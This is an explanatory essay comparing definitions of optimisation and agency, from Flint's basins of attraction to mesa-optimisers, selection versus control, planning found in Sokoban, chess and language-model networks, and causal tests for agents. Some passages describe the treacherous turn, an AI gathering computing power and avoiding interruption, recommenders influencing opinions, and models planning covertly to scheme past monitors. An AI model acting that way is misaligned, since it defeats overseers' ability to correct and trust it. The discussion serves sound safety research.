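### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan aimed his examples at a different kind of definition, under which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that standard, a bottle cap optimises for water staying in the bottle. Filan did not find this example fully convincing, because Yudkowsky's definition can exclude the cap on the grounds that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it than any goal. So he added the human liver, which is more complicated. Without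 his liver, Filan couldn't earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. But it seems wrong to say the liver is optimising his bank balance.

Filan later found that the same kind of definition also makes the opposite error. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about people who are responsible for what they do although they couldn't have done otherwise. For example, a thermostat might have a hidden backup that would take over if it failed. The room would be just as warm without the thermostat, so the definition doesn't count the thermostat as optimising the temperature, even though it is heating the room. Flint's definition still works in this case, because the room with both devices in it returns to the same temperature after a disturbance.

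Flint gives two reasons why the capped bottle isn't an optimising system. First, the target set is "all the water is inside", and the system ends up in that set only if it starts there, so the basin is no larger than the target. Second, if we move a water molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Flint regards these as two ways of making the same point.

The basin consists of the states that actually lead to the target, so we can't declare it to be larger. Water on the floor doesn't return to the bottle, so that state is outside the basin. If the bottle had a cap that let molecules in but never out, then in a sealed room it would gradually collect all the moisture in the air, and it would meet the definition.

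The answer works for the target Flint considers, but less well for other targets. If you shake a capped bottle of water and put it down, the water comes to rest at the bottom. The states in which it is at rest there are a tiny fraction of the states the water could be in inside the bottle, and the water returns to them after each shake. This makes the capped bottle an optimising system in the same way as the ball in the valley. The cap makes the system more robust, since a hard shake would spill water from an uncapped bottle. Flint can accept this, but doing so brings back the original discomfort about the bottle cap.

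The requirement that the basin be larger than the target also seems to exclude some systems that should count. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with arms and a workshop, devoted to staying on its bottle. Suppose it fights off anyone who tries to remove it but would give up once it was off. Then, like an ordinary cap, it only keeps the system in states where it started. We can fix this by including the attackers in the state and making the target "the cap is on and nobody is attacking it", so that the system moves from a large set of states to a smaller one. An ordinary cap can also outlast a few weak attackers, so the two caps differ in how much they can withstand. That seems right, but it depends on choosing the target carefully.

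For Flint, a person together with the economy is an optimising system, because the person will find ways around many obstacles to making money. The person's liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint says we shouldn't expect an answer to whether it is the part that does the optimising, just as we shouldn't expect one to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In such cases, Flint would drop the idea of an optimiser and ask only about whole systems.

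This concedes more than it needs to. Filan thinks a liver clearly optimises for some things, since it helps keep the body's chemistry steady, and denies only that it optimises for income. Flint's test can distinguish these goals. The liver responds to a fall in blood sugar by releasing glucose, which brings the level back up, but it does nothing different when the bank balance falls. So the liver and the blood together are an optimising system for blood sugar, and we can learn this by drawing a smaller boundary and disturbing one variable at a time. However, the test still requires us to run the system and watch what it does, which Filan hoped to avoid.

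### Attractors that aren't agents

The most obvious objection to Flint's definition is that it is too broad. A ball in a valley meets it, and so does a metal bar that is hot at one end, because the heat spreads until the whole bar is the same temperature. *Defining optimization* accepts this result, while granting that most people care about optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. Dovetail distinguishes agents from the ball by saying that agents are "trying" to make changes, but "trying" also needs a definition.

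A stricter condition is that the target be the system's own survival. *A Matter of Time* (2026), drawing on work by Francis Heylighen, describes the simplest goal-directedness in living things as a tendency to compensate for disturbances and maintain the conditions the system needs to continue existing. This condition excludes a ball, which does nothing to keep itself in existence. But it still admits some things that aren't agents, such as a candle flame, which returns to its usual shape after a draught and melts the wax that keeps it burning.

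*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) shows a simple attractor producing behaviour that nobody designed. The experiment used Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1 and some patterns travel across the grid while keeping their shape. Cool and colleagues made parts of the grid invisible to the patterns, then started each of four kinds of pattern in the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn. Three of the four tended to turn away from the invisible regions or travel along their edges. Cool and colleagues attribute this to the patterns' tendency to recover their shape. An invisible region on one side distorts the pattern, and by the time the pattern has recovered, it may be facing another way. Large turns happened only after long recoveries with a lot of distortion.

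To measure recovery, they had to define the target states. They took 5,400 snapshots of each kind of pattern, worked out a typical profile, and used the largest natural deviation from it as the limit. This is a reasonable way to apply a definition like Flint's, and it confirms that these systems are robust. The experiment doesn't require us to credit the patterns with a fear of the unknown, though a reader who saw only their paths might well do so. *A Matter of Time* makes the general point that a system can be robust, adaptive and self-maintaining while only restoring itself after disturbances, with no capacity to anticipate them.

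Kosoy thinks learning is missing. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, whereas the ball can handle only one kind of valley. Kosoy argues in the review that this matters for thinking about AI risk. If we worry about all optimising systems, we have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimises for higher temperatures. These are serious risks, but they need quite different solutions from AI. Flint does distinguish agents from other optimising systems, and gives the tree as an example of an optimising system that isn't an agent, but Kosoy replies that the essay doesn't explain the difference.

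Kosoy also objects to defining success by a set of target states, because a state is either in the set or not, whereas agents usually find some states better than others. In Flint's own example of making money, no bank balance counts as the final target, and Flint notes that there is "a continuous gradient" instead of a fixed point. We could replace the target set with a utility function and ask whether utility keeps rising despite disturbances. This would cover the example, but we would again have to decide which utility function to use.

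### One-step solvers

This definition leaves out some programs that clearly optimise. To minimise 2*x*² − 12*x*, a program can take the slope, 4*x* − 12, set it equal to zero and solve for *x* = 3. If someone changes the 12 to 16 before the last step, the program returns 4 and never corrects the mistake. A program that approached the same answer in many small steps would recover if someone overwrote its estimate. Most people would say both programs optimise, the first more efficiently, but only the second behaves like Flint's example.

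When a commenter raised this objection, Flint agreed that the definition doesn't match the ordinary use of the word "optimisation". Flint is mainly interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite disturbances, whatever we call them. Flint also pointed out that one-step methods are less common in practice than they seem. Many methods that look direct, including the quadratic formula, require a square root, which computers usually find by repeated correction.

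The commenter replied that such a loop corrects errors only in its own small part of the problem. An AI might use many of these loops and combine their results in a calculation that doesn't correct itself. We would then learn little about the goal of the whole AI from the goals of the loops.

Another defence is that the one-step solver does have a basin, because the memory cell for its answer can start with any number and always ends with 3. But by this standard, any program that always writes the same output is also an optimiser, including one that simply stores the number 3.

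The difficulty is smaller when the solver is part of a larger system. Suppose a controller measures the temperature of a room every minute and calculates in one step how much heat the room needs. The calculation can't recover from an error, but the controller can correct the room's temperature a minute later using a new measurement. Flint's definition therefore applies much better to a machine that acts on the world repeatedly than to one that gives a single answer.

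### Optimising for a limited time

Flint describes an optimising system as physically closed, meaning that nothing enters or leaves it. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never lead to the same later state. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), explains that a closed system as a whole therefore can't move from many states into few. Four states, for example, can't all move into a target set of two, because some of them would have to end up in the same state. So if we describe the world in full detail, the target set is never smaller than the basin.

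The range of states of one part of the system can still shrink. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, its position no longer shows where it started, but friction has heated the ground and the air, and the exact motion of their molecules still depends on the ball's path. Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to narrow the possible states of an object. It can release waste heat into the surroundings. It can record the original state in its own memory, as a one-way bottle cap that released no heat would have to do for each molecule it let in. Or, if it already has information about the object's state, it can use that information to remove the same amount of uncertainty from the object, with no increase in entropy anywhere else.

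So Flint's definition works only if we apply it to some of a system's variables, such as the position of the ball, and leave out the rest. This fits Flint's examples, which mostly concern the positions of things people care about. Flint also suggests assuming an outside source of power, but then the system isn't closed, and it also needs somewhere to put its waste heat.

Even the ball's position won't stay in the target forever. Some closed systems are *ergodic*, which roughly means that they eventually pass through all the states available to them. In such a system, heat in the ground would one day gather under the ball by chance and throw it back up the slope, though this would take an extremely long time. *Defining optimization* concludes that optimisation in these systems can only be temporary.

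Flint doesn't consider this a serious problem, since we say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will eventually fall apart. The suggested remedy is to specify a time T and ask only whether the system tends towards its target until then. Almost any reasonable T gives the same answer for a ball or a thermostat, but the choice matters for a tree. A seedling tends towards a full-grown tree over fifty years, but over a thousand years the same patch of ground may well tend towards a state in which the tree has died and rotted.

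## Optimisers as systems that search inside themselves

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options, such as possible actions, plans or policies, for those that score highly on an objective function that it explicitly represents. This definition concerns what the system computes, whereas Flint's test requires us to disturb the system and watch where it goes. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Flint's as one of the alternatives.

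The definition came out of a worry about machine learning. Training a neural network is a search for parameters that improve the network's score. The resulting network may not search for anything itself. An image classifier, for example, is trained for accuracy but generally doesn't optimise anything. However, training could also produce a network that searches through plans and picks the best by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the training score but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to work well in training.

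Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so the agent's behaviour there fits both objectives. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for the red objects. This sort of failure is why Hubinger and colleagues wanted to define optimisers by their internal structure. If the agent computes its actions by searching for those that score highest on its own objective, we can expect it to keep pursuing that objective in mazes unlike any it has seen. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

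They also expect training to produce search more often as tasks become more varied. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, roughly in Yudkowsky's sense, and the environment has *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that supplies *x* bits in whatever situation comes up. It divides the rest among the *N* situations as ready-made rules. The total for each situation is then

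(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*.

If *P* = 100 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², then with 2 kinds of situation the total is highest at *x* = 1, so 99 of the 100 bits go into rules. With 10 kinds, the best *x* is 5, and search takes 25 bits. With 20 kinds, search takes all 100. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable simplifications. The model still illustrates why they expected no search in a network that plays noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough, but thought that a network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A preference for short programs should also favour search, because a method for solving any maze takes less space to describe than the turns of one long maze. A penalty on running time should favour ready-made rules.

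### The chess engine and the table of moves

The chess engine meets the definition by design. Its options are moves, and its objective is the score it gives the resulting positions. The table of stored moves doesn't meet it, because it looks up one entry without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude any model that learns a separate output for every input. The search took place when somebody made the table, just as the search behind a bottle cap took place in its designer's head. So only the engine counts as an optimiser, though the two systems play identical games and Legg and Hutter's measure would give them the same score.

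The distinction makes no difference to an opponent facing a complete table, but it matters when something changes, such as the goal. The engine is retargetable, in Flint's terms, because reversing the sign of its scores would make it play to lose from every position, including positions nobody has ever seen. The table isn't, because we would have to rewrite it entry by entry to get the same effect.

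Search is harder to define. Suppose the table stores a number for every legal move in each position, and a short program plays the move with the highest number. This program compares options using a score that it represents, so it seems to meet the definition, although it is still just a table. An image classifier also typically scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. To exclude these cases, we need a further condition, perhaps that the system generates its options as it goes along, or that it scores them by predicting what they would lead to. Hubinger and colleagues don't supply one, and they acknowledge that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser. Their definition also excludes the one-step solver that Flint's definition left out, because the solver calculates its answer without trying any others.

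It is also unclear how the system must represent its objective. The paper's introduction requires it to do so "explicitly", but the glossary in MIRI's web version, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, requires only that the objective be "internally-represented". An objective spread across thousands of a network's parameters might satisfy the second wording but not the first.

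### Selection and control

Abram Demski responded to Hubinger and colleagues in *Selection vs Control* (2019), arguing that they had defined only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a system can try options, see how good each one is and keep the best. In *control*, it takes one action at a time with no retries, and each action affects what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps correcting its course and follows only one path. A later forum post, *Control vs Selection*, compares the missile with an imaginary device that can teleport you to any point in space and back. With it, you could find the target by selection, visiting one place after another.

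Selection is easier to measure than control. A selection process contains its own list of options and a way of scoring them, so we can compare its output with a randomly chosen option. A control process such as a missile takes only one path, and we have to imagine the others. This is the problem of the default distribution again, and Demski's distinction shows that it arises mainly for control.

A chess engine does both selection and control. Each game is a control problem, since the engine can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection. We can therefore judge it by the games it wins or by how well its moves score in its own calculations. An engine with a faulty model of the game could choose moves that score well in its calculations and still lose. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make a powerful controller.

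But Demski suspects that controllers become agent-like before they contain any search. A guided missile might have a simple model of where its target is going, represent the objective of hitting it, and steer by a fixed formula. It doesn't compare options, so it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The same is true of a thermostat, even though it represents its target temperature. The boundary between selection and control is also blurry. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can try each one as often as she likes, which resembles selection, but Demski classes this as control because every try costs money. Demski ends the post still somewhat confused about the whole issue.

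This matters for safety because a system might be dangerous without searching. Demski thinks that a controller with no search in it could be severely misaligned, although it wouldn't explicitly plan a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. For example, an AI might manage a company using a huge number of learned rules of thumb. If gathering computing power and avoiding interruptions tended to help in training, some of those rules would lead the AI to do both wherever they applied. Its owners would have much the same reason to worry as if it had worked out the advantages for itself.

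The bundle of rules can't devise a new course of action in a situation that the rules don't cover. Hubinger and colleagues see this ability as the main advantage of search, which can find the best action for each new case as it arises. The bundle's limitation is less reassuring the more situations its rules cover. A system trained on a very wide variety of tasks may rarely meet an entirely new situation, so it could do a great deal of harm before it met one that its rules didn't cover.

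### Planning in a Sokoban network

Hubinger and colleagues wrote before anyone had found a clear example of a mesa-optimiser. The best-studied candidate since then is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version trained for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Its designers gave it no explicit world model and no planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

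Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They began by training probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. They scored the probes by *F1*, which is 1 if a probe finds every case and gives no false alarms. Probes that read the second layer's numbers for the square and its eight neighbours scored about 0.93 for each direction. Probes that read the same nine squares directly from the board scored only about 0.4, so the network had computed a good deal about its future moves that those squares alone don't reveal.

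The probes' predictions for a whole board form a map of arrows, and Bush and colleagues watched these maps develop. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they joined, often several at once, which resembles *bidirectional search*. In one level's first map, a box went down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box and target. A few passes later, the map showed a longer route instead. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its maps became more accurate. It even formed paths on boards with no player to push the boxes. The network found another route when a new wall blocked the planned one, but it sometimes failed to use a shorter route that opened up when a wall disappeared.

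Bush and colleagues edited the maps to test whether they guided the network's moves. They built 200 levels where the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. Without these edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' pattern for "never" along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

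| Layer edited | Player takes the long way | Box takes the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Third, with patterns from untrained probes | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The percentages count only levels that the network went on to solve by the long route. The results are strong evidence that the network has plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives, as a search must, is weaker because it comes mostly from individual examples like the blocked corridor.

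In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the missing mechanism by examining the parameters of a similar network. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, store planned paths. Clearing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some parameters extend a path one square at a time. An obstacle puts a negative value at the end of a path, which spreads back and erases the last few steps so that another path can form. If a box has two possible routes, they suppress each other until the stronger one remains.

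Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, and that its objective differs slightly from the reward it was trained on. The reward included a small penalty for every step, but the values along a path do not depend on its length. The network usually takes short routes, but only because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

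This is clearly a search with an objective in a loose sense, since the network builds competing paths and the values in its channels determine which one wins. It is less clear that the network represents the objective explicitly. The preference for short routes is a by-product of how the search runs, not part of any score. Someone who located the values and took them for the whole objective would predict the wrong choice between a short and a long route.

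The definition also takes a lot of work to apply, as specialists needed years to understand this fairly small network. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI could do such work by giving a group of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings. They did best on what the network represents and missed the bidirectional search, the finding that bears most directly on whether the network is an optimiser.

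### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. They found that in many tactical positions it represents later moves of the best continuation, and that these representations affect its choice of the first move. They didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, which they regard as the mark of search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and some evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves.

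These results partly support the prediction that a network would need something like a tree search to play chess well. But this network learned by imitating the moves the engine's tree search chose, so much of its skill may be closer to a compressed table of moves, with some look-ahead added.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network's later layers can discard a winning move even when its look-ahead works normally, a result that is more awkward for a structural definition. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it, usually with a quieter move. In 97.0% of cases, the network's separate estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the winning move than for the move it chose. When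 they counteracted the later layers' bias towards safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

So a network can look ahead, find the right move, represent an accurate evaluation of it and still play something else. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to pursue its objective in new situations because it computes its behaviour from that objective. Finding a search inside a network doesn't establish this. We also have to show that the search controls the output and find out when other parts of the network override it.

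### Planning in language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may select a later word in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" internally before writing the next line. This representation influenced both the rhyme and the words that led up to it.

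Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity isn't enough. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an" only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Removing its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When the models wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

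*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe's result can mislead unless it is checked with an intervention. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that point with activity taken from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models still relied on the rhyming word itself. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the smaller Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

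Choosing a word and writing towards it is a simple way of pursuing a goal. But none of these experiments shows a model generating several possible lines and scoring them, so they don't show search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They also can't rule it out in the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than those tested, especially as some signs of planning grew stronger with model size. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that the type of network used in language models can, in principle, learn *depth-first search* from suitable step-by-step examples. This kind of search follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up. In the paper's construction, a network with *k* layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight.

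A language-model agent can also search in writing. Suppose it writes down three plans, predicts how each would turn out, and chooses the one that best fits its instructions. It has then compared options using an explicit objective that anyone can read. Whether the search was internal depends on whether the agent's notes are part of the system. The location of the search matters for safety because people can monitor plans that an agent writes down. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing anything down could scheme without alerting its monitors.

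## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. We can test for agency in this sense without looking inside the system, by changing what its actions do and seeing whether it then acts differently.

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The definition draws on Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act. A firm is an agent because it sets the price it expects to be most profitable, and would probably choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Shah's twitching robot isn't one either,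 because it would keep twitching whatever effect its twitches had.

Flint's test disturbs the state of a system, for example by opening a window in a heated room, but does not change the effects of the system's actions. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition does not specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. They designed their method to find the agent's decisions and what those decisions are for.

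### Mechanisms as variables

The method starts from an ordinary causal model. For the mouse on the ice, the variables are the direction the mouse tries to go in (*D*), the square it ends up in (*X*) and whether it gets the cheese (*U*). Arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. The mechanism of *X*, which determines how *X* depends on *D*, is the slipperiness of the floor, given by the probability *p* that the mouse moves in the direction it tries to go. The mechanism of *U* is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy.

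Kenton and colleagues then treat each mechanism as a variable too, written *D̃*, *X̃* and *Ũ*, so that arrows can also run between mechanisms. Causal modellers often assume there are no such arrows. For example, air gets colder with altitude by the same physical law in every country, however mountainous. A policy, however, can depend on other mechanisms. A mouse may well choose another direction once someone has moved the cheese.

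There are now two kinds of intervention. If we put the mouse in the left-hand square once, we change *X*, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If we put down sand that makes the floor permanently less slippery, we change *X̃*. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining a mouse that repeats the same trial many times and learns only between trials. A change to a mechanism then applies to every trial, and we measure the mouse's policy by watching many trials after it has finished learning.

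To check for an arrow between two variables, we change one, hold everything else fixed and see whether the other responds.

### The mouse and the cheese

Suppose a mouse moves in the direction it tries to go with probability *p*, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. This happens with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Trying to go left succeeds in the other cases.

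| Moves as intended (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Suppose the mouse learns the best policy in each setting. If we hold *q* at 0.9 and lower *p* from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse switches from right to left, so there is an arrow from *X̃* to *D̃*. If we hold *p* at 0.75 and lower *q* from 0.9 to 0.1, it also switches, so there is an arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃*. A mouse that always tried to go right would do equally well in the original setting, but its policy wouldn't change when *p* or *q* changed, so the method would find no agent.

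The mouse responds to both how slippery the floor is and where the cheese is, so we still need to find out whether it cares about its position or the cheese for its own sake. Suppose we give it cheese on half the trials, wherever the mouse ends up. Its position no longer affects whether it eats, so it stops adapting to the floor. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so we have no similar connection to cut there, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's location.

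Now suppose a coin toss decides where the mouse lands, whatever it tries to do. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese's location. This confirms that it had been responding because of the effects its choice would have.

In general, an arrow from *W̃* to *Ṽ* is *terminal* if *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* after we remove all of *W*'s effects on other variables, but stops responding after we remove all of *V*'s effects. For each terminal arrow, Kenton and colleagues label *V* a decision and *W* a utility. For the mouse, the direction is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is neither.

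Kenton and colleagues prove that this method gives the right labels under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally after every intervention, which real mice don't do. Another restricts how decisions and utilities can be connected, and they give examples where the method fails without it. If a robot and a person share the same utility, the method merges them into one agent. If an agent can influence its utility only by affecting another agent's policy, the method mislabels the first agent's decision as a chance event.

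The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the model includes. In *actor-critic* training, a common design for AI systems, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The method finds two agents: an actor whose utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, although the system as a whole pursues reward. If we leave the critic out of the model, the method finds a single agent that maximises reward.

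Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) justify the simpler one as a valid *abstraction*, a coarser causal model that faithfully represents the detailed one. They also treat utilities as functions of the variables, whereas Kenton and colleagues treat them as variables. They make this change because separate utility variables can be connected by logic, not by cause and effect, for example when one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. But the change brings back the triviality problem, because every variable is now an agent with a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

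### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of its heater makes a cold room colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the new effect of its action, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. Under Flint's definition, the thermostat, the heater and the room together qualify as an optimising system.

If the designers had known that a cooler would replace the heater, they would have made a thermostat that switches on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The result of the experiment depends on whether we replace the heater before or after someone designs the thermostat.

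In a comment on a forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, their co-author Tom Everitt wrote that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said a spinal reflex similarly inherits its agency from evolution, since the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. A "proper agent" would be agentic in itself, as humans are, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described these thoughts as only half-developed.

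Roman Leventov, in a critique of the full paper posted under the summary by Kenton and colleagues, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find "a system with its creation process" highly counterintuitive. The wider reading also includes many more things, even Filan's bottle cap, which is part of an agent if we include its manufacturers, because they would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. This reasonably explains where the cap's purpose came from, but it doesn't help us predict what the cap will do now that it is on the bottle.

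The same issue arises for trained AI systems. Suppose a network learns to play a video game, and someone swaps the left and right buttons after training. If its policy is frozen, the network will probably keep pressing the wrong button, although it would have learned the correct one if the swap had happened during training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

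Including that process can reveal a risk that an ordinary causal diagram doesn't show. Some researchers worried that recommender systems would push users towards extreme views, because this makes users easier to predict. They proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a user model predicts from the user's original opinions. The ordinary diagram suggests that the system then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, and so changes the policy that training produces. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system may therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

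A frozen network can still adapt in an important sense. If it was trained on many button layouts, it may detect after a few presses that someone has swapped the buttons, and correct for it. Its parameters haven't changed, and neither has its policy, if a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations. A language-model agent can also read that a tool now works differently and change how it uses it. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues mention Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. We still have to decide whether such a system has adapted its policy or only followed it.

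### Choosing and labelling the variables

Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to first sort the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't determine what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on before it moves. If we treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the model has no mechanism variables and the method finds no agent. If we label the location as a mechanism and the mouse's response as its policy, the method finds an agent, even though the causes and effects are the same.

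Ryan Carey raised a related objection in the comments on the forum summary. He said it isn't clear what counts as a policy in a physical body, or whether an ant that fights for its queen represents what the fight will achieve. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition's main achievement was showing how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt replied that the labels follow naturally if a situation repeats. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. The choice and the payout are ordinary variables that take a new value each round. Each machine's odds stay the same from round to round, and so does the program's policy unless the program learns. The odds affect the payout in one round, and that payout affects the policy in the next. If we leave the earlier round out of the model, a direct arrow runs from the odds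 to the policy, and the method correctly labels the choice as a decision and the payout as a utility.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops this into a general procedure. The procedure starts with a model of how a system learns step by step and derives a model of the system after learning has settled. Under certain conditions, we can read the second model as describing an agent with a goal.

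This works well for the slot machines, but Leventov argued that assuming policies don't change within a round is dangerous. A person can abandon a policy after a single event, and other people can plan around that possibility. Separating trials from learning is therefore least reliable for agents that reflect on their own plans, which are among the agents people worry about most.

Even with the mechanisms labelled, the results depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

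| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each row is a sensible description of the same events. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels are relative to a frame, and Abel and colleagues extend this point to agency in general. In the forum discussion, Kenton expected that merging variables would rarely change whether the method finds any agent at all, but had no results to support this. Leaving variables out can hide an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn when the grass needs it. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

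### Degrees of adaptation

Under this definition, a system either is an agent or is not, which fits poorly with the view, shared by Levine, that agency comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can cope with. If someone moves the mouse's cheese to the left, "always go right" has a regret of 0.40 per trial. A mouse that takes 100 trials to switch therefore loses about 40 pieces of cheese, while one that takes 10 loses about 4.

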